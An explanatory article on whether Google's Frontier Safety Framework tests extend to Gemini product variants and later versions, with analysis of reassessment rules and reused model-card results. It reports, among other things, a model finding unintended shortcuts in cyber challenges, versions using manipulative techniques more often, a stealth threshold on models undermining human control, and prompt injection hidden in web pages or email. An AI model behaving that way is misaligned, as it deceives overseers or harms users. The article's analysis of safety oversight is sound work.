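# Do Google's frontier safety tests cover the Gemini models inside Search, Workspace, Chrome and Android?

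## What a product variant is, and what the safety tests measure

Gemini is Google's family of large AI models, which work with text, images, sound and video. People can use Gemini directly, through an app or a programming interface for developers, or within other products such as Search, Gmail, Docs, the Chrome browser and Android phones. When Google releases a new Gemini model, it publishes a model card, a short document on the model's origin, distribution, test results and limits. For the strongest models, the card also summarizes tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with a biological weapon or with breaking into computer networks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the rules for those tests as part of a protocol for finding and limiting severe risks from the company's most capable models.

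The model card reports tests on one named model, but Search may answer questions with a slightly different one. In May 2025 Google put Gemini 2.5 into AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results, and AI Mode, the conversational form of Search, in the United States. Google's announcement, *AI in Search*, described the model as "a custom version of Gemini 2.5". "Custom" could mean a page of extra instructions or months of further training. Whether the published results hold for the model in Search depends on how Google customized it and on the kind of result.

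### How a variant can differ from the tested model

A product variant is the form in which Gemini runs inside a product. Training sets the model's weights, a very long list of numbers that determines how the model turns an input into an output. A product team can keep the weights unchanged and change only the software around them in at least four ways.

System instructions are text that a product team places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. The team behind an email product might use them to ask the model for short replies in the user's own tone. Another product can use the same model with different instructions.

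With retrieval, software fetches documents and adds them to the model's input, so the model can answer from information that wasn't in its training data, such as this morning's train timetable. Tools let the model act, for instance by running a search or clicking a button. AI Mode uses a technique of this sort, which Google calls query fan-out, to split a question into subtopics and send out many searches at once. Retrieval and tools don't change the model's weights, but a model with good tools can finish tasks that it can't finish without them.

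Routing means that software or the user picks which of a product's several models handles each request. Southern (2026), in *Google Adds Gemini 4 Argon To AI Mode For Pro & Ultra Subscribers*, reported on 13 October that Google had added its new flagship model to AI Mode for paying subscribers. Two people using AI Mode may therefore get answers from different models.

An output filter is a separate program that checks an answer before the user sees it and blocks or replaces what it catches. The filter doesn't change what the model can do, but it limits what users see.

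The other four methods change the weights or produce new ones. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as several thousand well-written email replies. This may cause the model to lose some of its earlier training, including its training to refuse dangerous requests.

An adapter is a small set of additional weights that engineers train while holding the original weights fixed. The software combines the two sets when the model runs, so one base model on a phone can serve a summarizer and a proofreader with two adapters. An adapter leaves the original file intact but changes the weights used to produce the answer, so for safety testing it counts as a change to the weights.

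Distillation trains a second model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The second model picks up some of the larger model's abilities, but it has its own weights and is a different model, even if their product names are similar.

Quantization rounds each of a model's weights so that it can be stored in fewer bits. Four billion weights take up 8 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 2 gigabytes at 4 bits each, which a phone can hold. The rounding changes every weight slightly and usually makes the model slightly worse, but it requires no further training.

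Product teams can combine any of these. For a phone, engineers might distill a model, quantize it, add adapters, and give it its own instructions and filter. The phrase "custom version" could describe a model with all of these changes or one with only different system instructions.

### What Google tests for

Google published the first version of the framework in May 2024, and the current one, version 3.1, is dated 17 April 2026. Its narrow purpose is to address the severe harm that "frontier models" could make possible. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, reserves that term for its most powerful foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other products build on. So the tests naturally focus on the most powerful Gemini models, with a separate rule for later versions of a model.

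The tests cover four risk domains. The first two are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and cyber attacks. The third is harmful manipulation, the use of a very persuasive model to do harm on a large scale. The fourth combines machine learning research and development, meaning AI that speeds up AI research, with misalignment, meaning AI that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Google chose these domains because its internal experts judged severe harm most likely there, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*.

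In each domain, Google sets at least one Critical Capability Level (CCL), a level of capability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to such harm, then determines the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to complete one of them. Suppose an untrained group would get stuck at two steps of a plan. The CCL would be the ability to get the group past those two steps, and a model's general knowledge of chemistry would matter only to the extent that it helped with them.

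Version 3.1 added a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for risks of significant but not severe harm. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a post Google updated for the new version, that TCLs are meant to spot "potential less extreme risks sooner". Only two of the four domains have a TCL so far.

| Domain | Critical Capability Level | Tracked Capability Level |
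|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough help, in reference scenarios, to add expected harm at severe scale | Gives the same actors enough help to create a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm |
| Cyber | Gives enough help with high-impact cyber attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | None |
| Harmful manipulation | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes contexts, with added expected harm at severe scale (exploratory) | None |
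| Machine learning R&D and misalignment | Acceleration: use of the model has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. Automation: the model can fully do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Stealth and situational awareness: without further safeguards, Google cannot rule out that the model significantly undermines human control |

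In the misuse domains, Google measures "uplift", the help a model gives, against a world without generative AI. The acceleration level, unlike the others, depends on what has happened inside an AI company, so a low test score could not settle whether it has been reached. For the research levels, Google therefore allows evidence of its own progress to be used alongside the tests. It is unclear what it would mean to check the Gemini in someone's inbox against the acceleration level.

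Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL to give warning, because it assesses models at intervals and a model that is safely under a CCL at one assessment could pass it before the next. A model that crosses the alert threshold has not reached the CCL, but Google must assess how close it is and prepare a response plan. The plan will mostly consist of safeguards, though Google may also move the alert threshold if it judges that the CCL is still distant and the risk acceptable.

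Early warning evaluations test a model's dangerous capabilities to show how close it is to a CCL or TCL. Testers build them from specific threat scenarios and try to draw out the best the model can do, using extra computing time and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan, use tools and try again. Google says it does this partly to assess the systems people are likely to build with the model. If a model with a browser and a code interpreter still fell well short of a CCL in testing, the result also covers a product variant that adds a browser and little else, but it may not cover one with better tools than the testers used.

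The full judgment, which Google calls a critical capability assessment, combines these evaluations with other evidence such as expert opinion. Google acknowledges that it involves "some level of subjective analysis". In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the outside newsletter frontierrisk welcomed the TCLs but objected that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The objection has some force for variants in particular. Google's staff concluded that a particular model was "below the CCL" from a collection of evidence, so an outsider cannot extend that conclusion to another model simply by comparing two scores.

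### Capability results and safeguard results

The tests described so far produce capability results, which show what a model can do without safeguards. A safeguard result shows how well a particular deployment stops people from using a dangerous capability. Google calls the risk it assesses without safeguards inherent risk, and the risk that remains with safeguards in place residual risk. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows the same division. Each misuse domain has its own capability assessment, and a separate chapter covers misuse safeguards, including resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse.

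Argon also shows why the division has become important. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes Google's finding that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the CCLs for cyber attack and biological information, and the stealth TCL. This is a capability result because it concerns the "unmitigated" model. Google responded with several safeguards, including classifiers, probes of the model's internal activity, monitors that read its written reasoning, and action against the accounts of people who misuse it.

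Some users get Argon without part of that stack. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* quotes a statement by Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, that trusted defenders and Google's own teams would receive the model "without cyber guardrails" so that they could use its full abilities in defense. If the underlying weights are the same, the cyber capability result applies to both the guarded and unguarded versions. The jailbreak tests on the guarded version don't measure the safety of the unguarded one, for which Google is relying on its choice of users.

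If a tested model is below the CCL in some domain, and a variant is no more capable than that model in the same domain, then the variant is also below the CCL and does not need its own test. The difficulty is in the second condition, which is plausible for a quantized copy or a small distilled model with no extra tools. It is much less safe to assume for a model fine-tuned on security research, because a variant can be weaker than its parent in general but stronger in one narrow field. If the parent has reached the CCL, a weaker variant may or may not have reached it, and the cautious course is to assume it has until a test shows otherwise.

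Safeguards do not follow the same order, because a weaker model can be easier to jailbreak than a stronger one. Some safeguards are trained into the weights, such as the model's tendency to refuse certain requests, and fine-tuning can disrupt them. Others are programs that run on a server. A product team may not connect them, and they cannot monitor a model that runs offline on a phone. User verification and account bans work only if users have accounts. In its discussion of stolen models, Google notes that unauthorized modification of the weights may allow someone to remove safeguards "trained into or deployed with the model". A product team that fine-tunes a model is not trying to remove its safeguards, but it is changing the same weights.

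The same safeguards can be adequate for one deployment and inadequate for another, because Google judges residual risk partly by a deployment's scope. A small private trial may pose much less risk than a release as public as Search.

How much this matters depends on whether the model has reached a CCL or TCL. Under the framework, if a model has reached neither, Google considers that sufficient to make the risk of deploying it acceptable. A sound argument that a variant is no more capable than such a model is then nearly enough to show that the variant's risk is acceptable too. Once a model reaches a misuse CCL or TCL, Google requires safeguards that reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level before external deployment. For a CCL, it also requires a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the safeguards do this. Evidence from another deployment can support that argument only to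 the extent that the two deployments have similar safeguards and users.

### Severe risks and ordinary faults

Most complaints about AI in Google's products are about faults that don't involve a CCL, such as AI Overviews giving the wrong closing time for a pharmacy or Gemini inventing a sentence in a contract summary. Bad medical advice doesn't involve one either, even though it can seriously harm someone. Google leaves such risks to its other responsibility and safety practices, which run alongside the framework.

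The two subjects are easy to confuse because Google reports them together. According to thezvi's summary, Argon's model card lists hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) among the model's limitations and bans medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. The same card summarizes the frontier safety assessment. Argon's hallucination rate fell by more than two-thirds, which helps in a search engine but has no bearing on how close the model is to the biological CCL.

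In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, and a model that reads the text carries them out, perhaps by forwarding private messages. The Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* lists prompt injection among the four areas in which Google strengthened Argon's safeguards, but the framework has no capability level for it. A model's resistance to such attacks also depends heavily on the product around it. An assistant that can only summarize a page can leak far less than one that can read and send the user's email.

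## How the framework treats later versions of a model

Google tests a new frontier model in full before anyone outside the company uses it. Later versions get a lighter check, and Google repeats the full tests only if the model has changed enough to matter. These rules come from version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework, which is apparently still current. Google DeepMind's list of versions ended at 3.1 in a copy from 29 July 2026, and *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) still called it the newest edition on 23 September. Google promises to review the framework at least once a year, so the next review is due by April 2027.

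### What counts as the same model

In the glossary of version 3.1, Google defines a frontier model as one whose general capabilities, in reasoning and in pursuing a goal over many steps, "near or exceed those of other Google models". The threshold therefore rises as Google's models improve, and a model that was at the frontier in 2025 may be well behind it a year later. A small model for phones would normally fall below the threshold from the start.

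Engineers save checkpoints (copies of a model's weights at one point in training) and often train the finished model further for a particular use. Google counts checkpoints and versions as the same model if their base capabilities "stem primarily from the same foundational training run". It doesn't define that run, but the phrase most naturally means pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data. Post-training is all later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse dangerous requests.

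Under this definition, a Gemini model with months of extra training for Search still counts as the model it started from. There must be some limit, because post-training can add a good deal of ability in areas like coding, but Google doesn't say how much added ability would stop a model from meeting the "primarily" condition.

Google also notes that "model" in the framework may mean a single checkpoint or version. This makes some of its rules ambiguous. For example, Google accepts the risk of "a model" that has reached no capability level, but "a model" here could mean the whole family of versions or only the version that Google assessed.

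### Two conditions for a new assessment

Google conducts a full critical capability assessment before it first deploys a new frontier model externally. Before deploying a later version externally, it conducts another only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance, and only if Google believes these changes could materially undermine its justification for treating the model's risks as acceptable.

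A version that has become much better at translating Portuguese meets the first condition but not the second, because the decision to accept the model's risks did not depend on its Portuguese being poor. Google's own example of an increase that meets both is a version that reaches a CCL its predecessor did not.

The further the earlier model was from the CCL, the more a later version can improve before the second condition applies. Suppose Google judged that a score of 80 out of 100 on a cyber test meant a model had reached the CCL. (The numbers are invented, and Google's actual judgment doesn't rest on a single score.) A model that scored 30 could gain 20 points and still be far from the CCL, but for a model that scored 75, a gain of 5 would be enough to overturn the reason for accepting its risk.

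The conditions work less well for a model that has already reached a CCL, because Google then relies on safeguards to justify accepting the risk. A later version that refuses fewer dangerous requests weakens that justification. But if it has gained no capability, it does not meet the first condition, and Google would have to catch the problem in its separate review of safeguards.

Google compares each new version with the last checkpoint that went through a full assessment. This is a sensible baseline because a comparison with the previous release would miss gains that accumulate over several updates. If four updates in a row each add 4 points on the invented test, the fourth is only 4 points better than the third but 16 points better than the model Google assessed.

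### The lighter check

Google uses a material capability change assessment to find out whether a version has improved enough. It typically assesses various checkpoints at the end of a post-training run. The assessment draws on the version's provenance (which model it came from and how), size, modality (whether it handles text, images, sound or video), and performance on general benchmarks (standard tests of abilities like mathematics and coding).

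This is enough to recognize a model that has improved generally, but it's less reliable for narrow gains. A version trained on thousands of reports of software flaws could get much better at breaking into computers while its general scores hardly moved. Google "may" also run light versions of its early warning evaluations, including automated benchmarks, to confirm that the version remains below the capability levels, but the rule doesn't require it to.

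Google also says it "may" apply the lighter check to a model behind the frontier to see whether it needs a full assessment, but gives no criteria for when it will. Many models suited to a cheap or fast product could fall into this group.

The alert thresholds provide some protection between full assessments. If progress is faster than expected, Google may test more often or move the thresholds. But it sets no alert thresholds for the TCLs, so a model could be just under a TCL without triggering a warning.

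### Four invented variants

Suppose Google has assessed a new frontier model, found it below every capability level and released it to developers. Four product teams then build something from this parent model.

Whether the rule for later versions applies to the Gemini models in these four products depends on whether putting a model inside a product counts as external deployment. Google defines external deployments as "model releases to entities outside of Google" and doesn't mention products. The phrase "model releases" seems to cover any way of making a model available, because Google also uses it for use by its own employees, who mostly don't receive the weights. Argon's model card also supports this reading. According to thezvi, it lists AI Mode beside the Gemini app and the developer interface as places where people can use the model. This reading is more natural than one that requires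 outsiders to receive the model itself, which would exclude Search users because they receive only answers. It makes all four product launches external deployments, though none is the parent model's first, because developers already have access to it.

Suppose an email team adds two pages of system instructions about tone and length to a parent model without changing its weights. Google doesn't have to test the model again. It is plainly the same model, it hasn't had the post-training run that usually prompts the lighter check, and instructions about tone hardly add meaningful new capabilities. The glossary doesn't define "version", so it's unclear whether the parent with new instructions counts as one, but the answer makes little difference here.

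If a search team trains the parent model further on half a million search questions with good answers, the result is a later version of the same model. A material capability change assessment would typically come at the end of that training. If the new version writes better summaries but otherwise scores like its parent, Google can stop there. If it has also become much better at combining technical sources, the first condition holds, and Google has to decide whether the gain could bring the model to a biological or chemical capability level. It may run the automated early warning evaluations to help it decide, but it doesn't have to. Since Google gives no figure for a "material" increase, an outsider with both versions' scores couldn't tell whether the rule required a new assessment.

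A small model that a phone team distills from the parent is harder to classify. It has its own training run, which suggests that it's a different model, but it learned much of what it can do from the parent, so one could argue that its base capabilities come indirectly from the parent's run. For a very small model, the two readings have nearly the same result. If it's a different model, it's too weak to be a frontier model, so Google may apply the lighter check but doesn't have to assess it in full. If it's a version of the parent, it fails the first condition because it has gained nothing over the parent.

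The two readings give different results for a distilled model that is almost as good as its parent. As a separate model, it would count as a new frontier model because its capabilities are near those of Google's best, and it would need a full assessment before its first external deployment. As a later version, it would not need one unless it had gained some capability. Such models are not unusual, since companies distill models to keep most of the ability at a lower cost. Google could settle the question by adding a sentence to the glossary.

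Finally, a browser team might keep the parent's weights and add tools for opening pages, filling in forms and running code. The framework doesn't make clear whether these are "meaningful new capabilities". The first condition concerns capabilities that "the model has", and the added tools don't change what the weights can do. But Google elsewhere defines CCLs for "frontier AI models or systems", and a model with a browser is a system. The original assessment covers this system only if the testers gave the parent comparable tools.

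If the testers didn't try the model with a product's tools, the rule for later versions doesn't require Google to check it again when only the tools change, because a new check usually follows a post-training run. Google could still carry one out. It manages risk "as appropriate" before and after deployment, and when it identifies risks it considers a model's affordances, meaning the actions its tools and permissions make possible.

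### After a model reaches a capability level

If the parent model has reached a capability level, a variant can require a review even if it has gained no capability. Before external deployment, Google requires a residual risk assessment for a misuse TCL or CCL, and also a safety case for a CCL.

In the residual risk assessment, Google may consider how often the model refuses dangerous requests, how likely people are to get around or switch off the safeguards, whether anyone has misused similar models before, and the scope of the deployment. It may also consider what other companies offer. If a rival's public model has reached the same level with weaker safeguards, Google can argue that its own deployment adds little risk. Google could make that argument equally well for any variant, including one with worse safeguards than its parent model.

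External deployment can go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable. The evidence must suggest that the added likelihood of harm "from the proposed external deployment" is acceptably low. That last phrase is new in version 3.1 and ties the decision to a particular deployment. On a strict reading, even the email assistant with two pages of instructions needs its own decision once its parent model has reached a capability level, because its users and filters differ from those of the developer interface. A looser reading, which Google doesn't rule out, would let the company make one decision for a whole group of planned products.

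After deployment, Google may revise the assessment based on monitoring and incidents. Any material change to a safety case goes back to the same governance function.

In the domain of AI research and misalignment, the review also covers high-risk internal deployments, such as using a model to automate AI research within Google. For the stealth TCL, which concerns a model's ability to evade oversight, Google can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities, or tendencies, that would make the ability dangerous. Further training can change a model's tendencies without changing its abilities, so a favorable judgment about the parent model doesn't automatically cover a fine-tuned version.

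A safety case is mandatory only when a model reaches a CCL, so the requirement depends on whether Google considers the level "reached". In thezvi's quotation, Google said only that it could not rule out Argon "approaching" two CCLs.

Protecting the weights is a separate requirement. For models at a misuse CCL, Google recommends Security Level 2+, which is a level from the research organization RAND's scale with added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. A variant that runs on Google's servers can share its parent model's protection, but the weights of a variant that runs on a phone are on devices Google doesn't control. A small phone model is less likely to reach a CCL, but if one did, Google would need to use one of the alternatives in the rule, such as judging that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

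### The exception for low-risk deployments

Google's framework allows it to skip the critical capability assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as a trial with a few trusted testers. The governance function must first find that the residual risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a TCL or CCL. For a CCL, it also needs a safety case. In effect, Google relies on the small, closed setting to contain the model in case it is dangerous.

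The exception covers only small, private releases to particular groups or organizations. Google couldn't use it for a public launch in Search, Gmail or Chrome, but a Workspace feature on trial at two companies might qualify. Google first gave Argon to a similarly narrow group, trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind Programme, and planned to add paying developers and subscribers later, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model to hunt security*. The article doesn't show that Google used the exception, and Google's report on Argon includes capability assessments.

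If the exception is read literally, a public launch that follows a trial with trusted testers is not the "first" external deployment, because the glossary already counts the trial as one. The launch would then fall under the rule for later versions, and Google would have to compare the model with the last checkpoint that had a full assessment, which might not exist. Google presumably means that the full assessment is due before the first deployment outside the exception, but it would be better to write that down.

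### What changed from version 3.0

Google published version 3.0 in September 2025, seven months before version 3.1. The two differ on later versions and product launches in several ways.

| Subject | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| When a later version needs a new assessment | It has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance | The same, and Google believes the increase could materially undermine its justification for accepting the risk |
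| When this duty ends | Google retires the model or deploys a more capable one | No end stated |
| Usual time for the check | For example, after a pre-training or post-training run | Typically after a post-training run |
| Models behind the frontier | No provision | Google may apply the lighter check |
| Low-risk external deployments | No exception | Google may skip the full assessment |
| Review before external deployment of a model at a misuse level | Safety case for each CCL | Residual risk assessment for each TCL or CCL, plus a safety case for a CCL |

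Google added the second condition in version 3.1 of the framework. Version 3.0 had included the same idea only as the reason for reassessing improved models, since a material change in capability may mean that the old justification no longer holds. Under version 3.1, an improved model needs a new risk assessment only if it also meets this condition. The model with better Portuguese would have needed one under version 3.0 but doesn't under version 3.1.

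In practice, the change may be smaller than it looks. Google already wrote in version 3.0 that it need not repeat steps "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate", so it could have dealt with the Portuguese case quickly. But Google used to have to complete an assessment for every material improvement, even if it reused old work to do so. Now it must do a new critical capability assessment only if it first decides that the improvement matters.

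The change log for version 3.1 doesn't list the second condition separately and mentions only "more detail on our risk management process", which Rijo counts among three editorial changes. That understates the change for later versions of a model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The comparison lists Google's framework at version 3.0, so readers who look up that version will find the older rule, which has only one condition.

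Version 3.1 is stricter in another respect, because it has no cutoff for reassessing later versions of a model. Under version 3.0, Google no longer had to reassess them once it deployed a more capable model. A product may well keep an older or cheaper model after a new flagship appears, and Google could have retrained that older model several times without having to assess it again under that rule.

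### Who makes the decision

Google DeepMind (2025) promised that, under version 2.0 of the framework, a "corporate governance body" would have to approve a model's safety case before general availability. Later versions call for review before external deployment, which can begin before general availability, but they don't identify the reviewers any more clearly. In the single-paragraph governance section of version 3.1, Google writes that it has clearly allocated responsibility for assessing and mitigating risks, with legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating difficult cases.

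A review of version 3.1 on frontierrisk, where members of the AI governance research group GovAI write in a personal capacity, called this section "thin". It noted that Google doesn't say who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree. It also criticized Google for saying it may involve outside experts "as needed" without specifying when or with what information. Anthropic, by comparison, has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

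These gaps matter a good deal for product variants because the second condition depends on what Google believes, and the framework doesn't show which team decides that. If the search team judges whether its own fine-tune has improved in a way that matters, its launch date gives it a reason to answer no. A separate safety team would have less reason to do so.

Google also does not promise in the framework to publish its decision on whether a later version needs a new assessment. The disclosure section concerns models that have reached a CCL and pose an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. In those cases, Google aims to inform the relevant government authorities. Under the framework, Google could conclude that a customized model for Search needs no new assessment without disclosing that conclusion or the reasons for it.

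When introducing version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) defended the general approach by saying that it deals with risks "in proportion to their severity" and reserves the most rigorous treatment for the most critical threats. The case for this is strong because products change so often. Argon's safety and security report has 217 pages, by thezvi's count, and Google lists outside safety testing and jailbreak tests among its contents. If every revised set of instructions required work on that scale, Google would have to either update its products rarely, which would also delay safety fixes, or keep up the pace and let the assessments become a formality. Most variants are probably no more capable than the models they are based on, so a quick check that singles out the exceptions leaves specialists more time for models that could be dangerous. frontierrisk criticized the governance section but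 welcomed the clearer account of when and how Google reassesses new versions.

The argument depends on whether the quick check of size and general benchmarks detects the right changes. It should detect a model that has become stronger overall, which is probably the most important case. It is much less likely to detect a narrow gain from fine-tuning, and it can't show what new tools add to unchanged weights unless someone runs the benchmarks with those tools. Google could detect many of these gains, and still keep testing proportionate, by running its automated early warning evaluations on every fine-tuned version and after every major addition of tools. Version 3.1 of the framework already permits such tests, so the main change would be to replace "may" with "will".

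## How Gemini model cards reuse another model's results

Google publishes frontier safety results by named model, but some come from an earlier version or a different model. The practice goes back at least to Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes the model as neither a modification nor a fine-tune of a prior model, so it was due a full assessment under version 3.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework. Google found that the model had reached no critical capability level (CCL). Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the details, including which version of the model was used for each test.

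| Domain | Main result for Gemini 3 Pro | Version tested |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Accurate and occasionally actionable answers, but generally not new or detailed enough to help attackers significantly | Full tests on a similar earlier version, limited further tests on the final one |
| Cyber | Solved 11 of 12 older hard challenges and 0 of 13 newer ones; alert threshold met | Final version for the older challenges |
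| Harmful manipulation | More effective than a non-AI baseline on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro | Several versions, including the final one |
| Machine learning R&D | Substantially below the alert threshold | Several versions, including the final one |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | Solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges | Similar earlier version |

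Gemini 3 Pro came closest to a CCL in the cyber domain. Each of the older challenges tests one step of an attack, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard ones, up from 6 for Gemini 2.5 models. It found an unintended shortcut in two of the 11, but Google's experts counted them because they thought it could probably have solved both properly. The newer challenges simulate a whole attack. The model has to scout a network, break in, look around and break in again. Gemini 3 Pro finished none of them, which Google took as confirmation that it was below the CCL.

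Scores like these make a moderate improvement hard to see. A later version can gain at most one point on the older set. On the newer set, it could get much further into every attack and still score 0 of 13, so Google would miss the improvement unless it also recorded how far the model got.

### The earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro

For CBRN, Google ran the full tests on a "similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro. It kept those results because general capability tests showed no material change from that version to the final one. As a precaution, Google also ran limited CBRN tests on the final version, and the results did not justify repeating the full set. The outside testers also worked with the earlier version. Google used the earlier version for its stealth and situational awareness tests too. It mentions no further run of these tests on the final model and writes only that it expected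 similar performance.

This is a small step, from one version of a model to a later one. Experts need time to test whether a model helps with four kinds of weapon, and repeating these tests after every late adjustment would delay a release without teaching Google much. But the model card repeats the table of results without mentioning the earlier version, so anyone who reads only the card will assume that every result comes from the model they can use.

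Some of the CBRN evidence Google used to judge Gemini 3 Pro came from a weaker model. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomized trial of novices doing laboratory work in a biological threat scenario. Some had help from AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the others had only the internet. Google considered the preliminary results as a sign of how information from a model translates into physical work. The trial is useful for that purpose because written tests measure practical laboratory skill badly. But it can't establish the most that Gemini 3 Pro could help novices, because a stronger model might help them more.

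Google also tested Gemini 3 Pro in Deep Think mode, an optional setting that improves its performance on complex problems, and got results consistent with the original assessment. It had good reason to check, because Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, from the previous generation, had reached the CBRN alert threshold. At first Google couldn't rule out that the earlier model had also reached the CCL, but further analysis confirmed that it hadn't.

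### Gemini 3 Flash and the argument from lower capability

Google released Gemini 3 Flash, which is based on Gemini 3 Pro, in December 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports no frontier safety tests on Flash itself. Google reasoned that because Flash was less capable than Pro, and Pro had reached no CCL, "we can rely on results reported for Gemini 3 Pro". It called Flash "unlikely to reach any CCLs", which is slightly weaker than its finding that Pro did not reach them.

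This argument works only if Flash is less capable in each risk domain, which a lower average on general benchmarks doesn't guarantee. For example, Gemini 3 Pro significantly outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro on general benchmarks, but Google found that in many cases it scored lower on the stealth and situational awareness challenges.

In most domains the assumption probably did little harm, since Gemini 3 Pro was some way below the CCLs. The concern is greatest for cyber, because Pro had already met the alert threshold and a weaker model might or might not meet it. Flash may well have met it, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did and Flash significantly outperformed that model on a range of general benchmarks. Google DeepMind doesn't address this in the Flash card and refers readers to the Pro card for risks and mitigations.

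The CBRN result for Flash also depends on two inferences. Google applied the result from the earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro to the final version, and then to Flash. Both inferences may be sound, but an error in the first would also affect the second.

Lower capability also doesn't indicate how a model tends to behave. A model can be less persuasive than its parent and still try to manipulate people more often. In its manipulation tests, Google measured how often a model used manipulative techniques separately from how well they worked. Versions of Gemini 3 Pro used these techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but were not significantly more effective in a 610-person study of changes in opinion and willingness to donate or sign a petition.

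### Gemini 3.8 Flash and the argument from no material increase

In September 2026 Google used a different argument for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google relied on the results for Gemini 3.7 Flash because it had found no material increase in capability in the relevant domains. Under this argument, the new model can be stronger than the tested one, as long as the difference is small enough.

Google released several Flash models in quick succession. A 23 November copy of *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index of all its cards, gives the following dates for 2026.

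| Model | Date on the index |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 March |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October |

The index lists no new Pro model between February and October. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) calls that model the company's most advanced for complex tasks, so there was no stronger Gemini model whose results the company could reuse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came out less than two weeks later, and it would be easy to argue that a light model was less capable than such a recent Pro model. By August, that was harder to argue for a new Flash model, because the latest Pro model was six months old and Gemini 3 Flash had already beaten an older Pro model.

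The Gemini 3.8 Flash result relies on 3.7 Flash, so its support depends on whether Google assessed 3.7 Flash in full or reused an earlier model's results. If 3.7 Flash relied on 3.6 Flash, and 3.6 Flash on 3.5 Flash, the last full assessment was at least three versions before 3.8 Flash. To find out how much testing supports the 3.8 result, a reader has to follow the references from card to card until they reach a model with its own assessment.

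### What each argument requires

Suppose a full test in one domain gives each model a single score. Let s(P) be the tested model's score and s(V) the score the later model would get if Google tested it. T is the score at which a model reaches the CCL, and d is the largest increase Google would consider immaterial.

| Argument | What must be true | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Lower capability (Gemini 3 Flash) | s(P) < T and s(V) ≤ s(P) | s(V) < T |
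| No material increase (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | s(P) + d < T and s(V) ≤ s(P) + d | s(V) < T |

Google can repeat the argument from lower capability without weakening it, because if a second model is weaker than the tested one and a third is weaker than the second, the third is also weaker than the tested one. The argument from no material increase weakens with each repetition, because each new version may score up to d higher than the one before. After n versions without a full test, it follows only that the latest score is at most s(P) + n × d.

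All the numbers in this example are invented. The CCL is at 60 points, and Google treats any increase of up to 6 points as immaterial. It tests version A in full and measures 40, then compares each new version only with the one before. The "true score" is what a full test would show, and the last two columns give the highest score consistent with the argument.

| Version | True score | Increase over the previous version | Highest possible score if Google fully tests only A | Highest possible score if Google also fully tests D |
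|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | | 40 | 40 |
| B | 44 | 4 | 46 | 46 |
| C | 49 | 5 | 52 | 52 |
| D | 53 | 4 | 58 | 53 |
| E | 58 | 5 | 64 | 59 |
| F | 62 | 4 | 70 | 65 |

No single increase exceeds 6 points, yet version F is past the CCL. If Google tests only A in full, its argument covers versions B, C and D, but not E, which could be as high as 64. E is actually below 60, but Google would have no grounds for believing so.

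A full test of D replaces the ceiling of 58 with a measured score of 53, and the ceilings for later versions are then calculated from 53. The argument now covers E, which can score at most 59, but not F, which could score as high as 65. The test removes the uncertainty that had built up since A, but D is still 13 points closer to the CCL than A was. As scores approach the CCL, each full test covers fewer later versions, and a test with a measured score of 54 or more would cover none.

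Google's rule compares each version with the last fully assessed checkpoint. This would stop the drift earlier, because version C is already 9 points above A. The comparison between 3.8 Flash and 3.7 Flash follows the rule only if 3.7 Flash had a full assessment.

### Why real scores are harder to compare

Google doesn't give values for T or d in the model cards, and experts review the cyber results before deciding whether a model has reached the critical capability level (CCL). Gemini 3 Pro's scores therefore don't show how much higher a later model could score without reaching the CCL.

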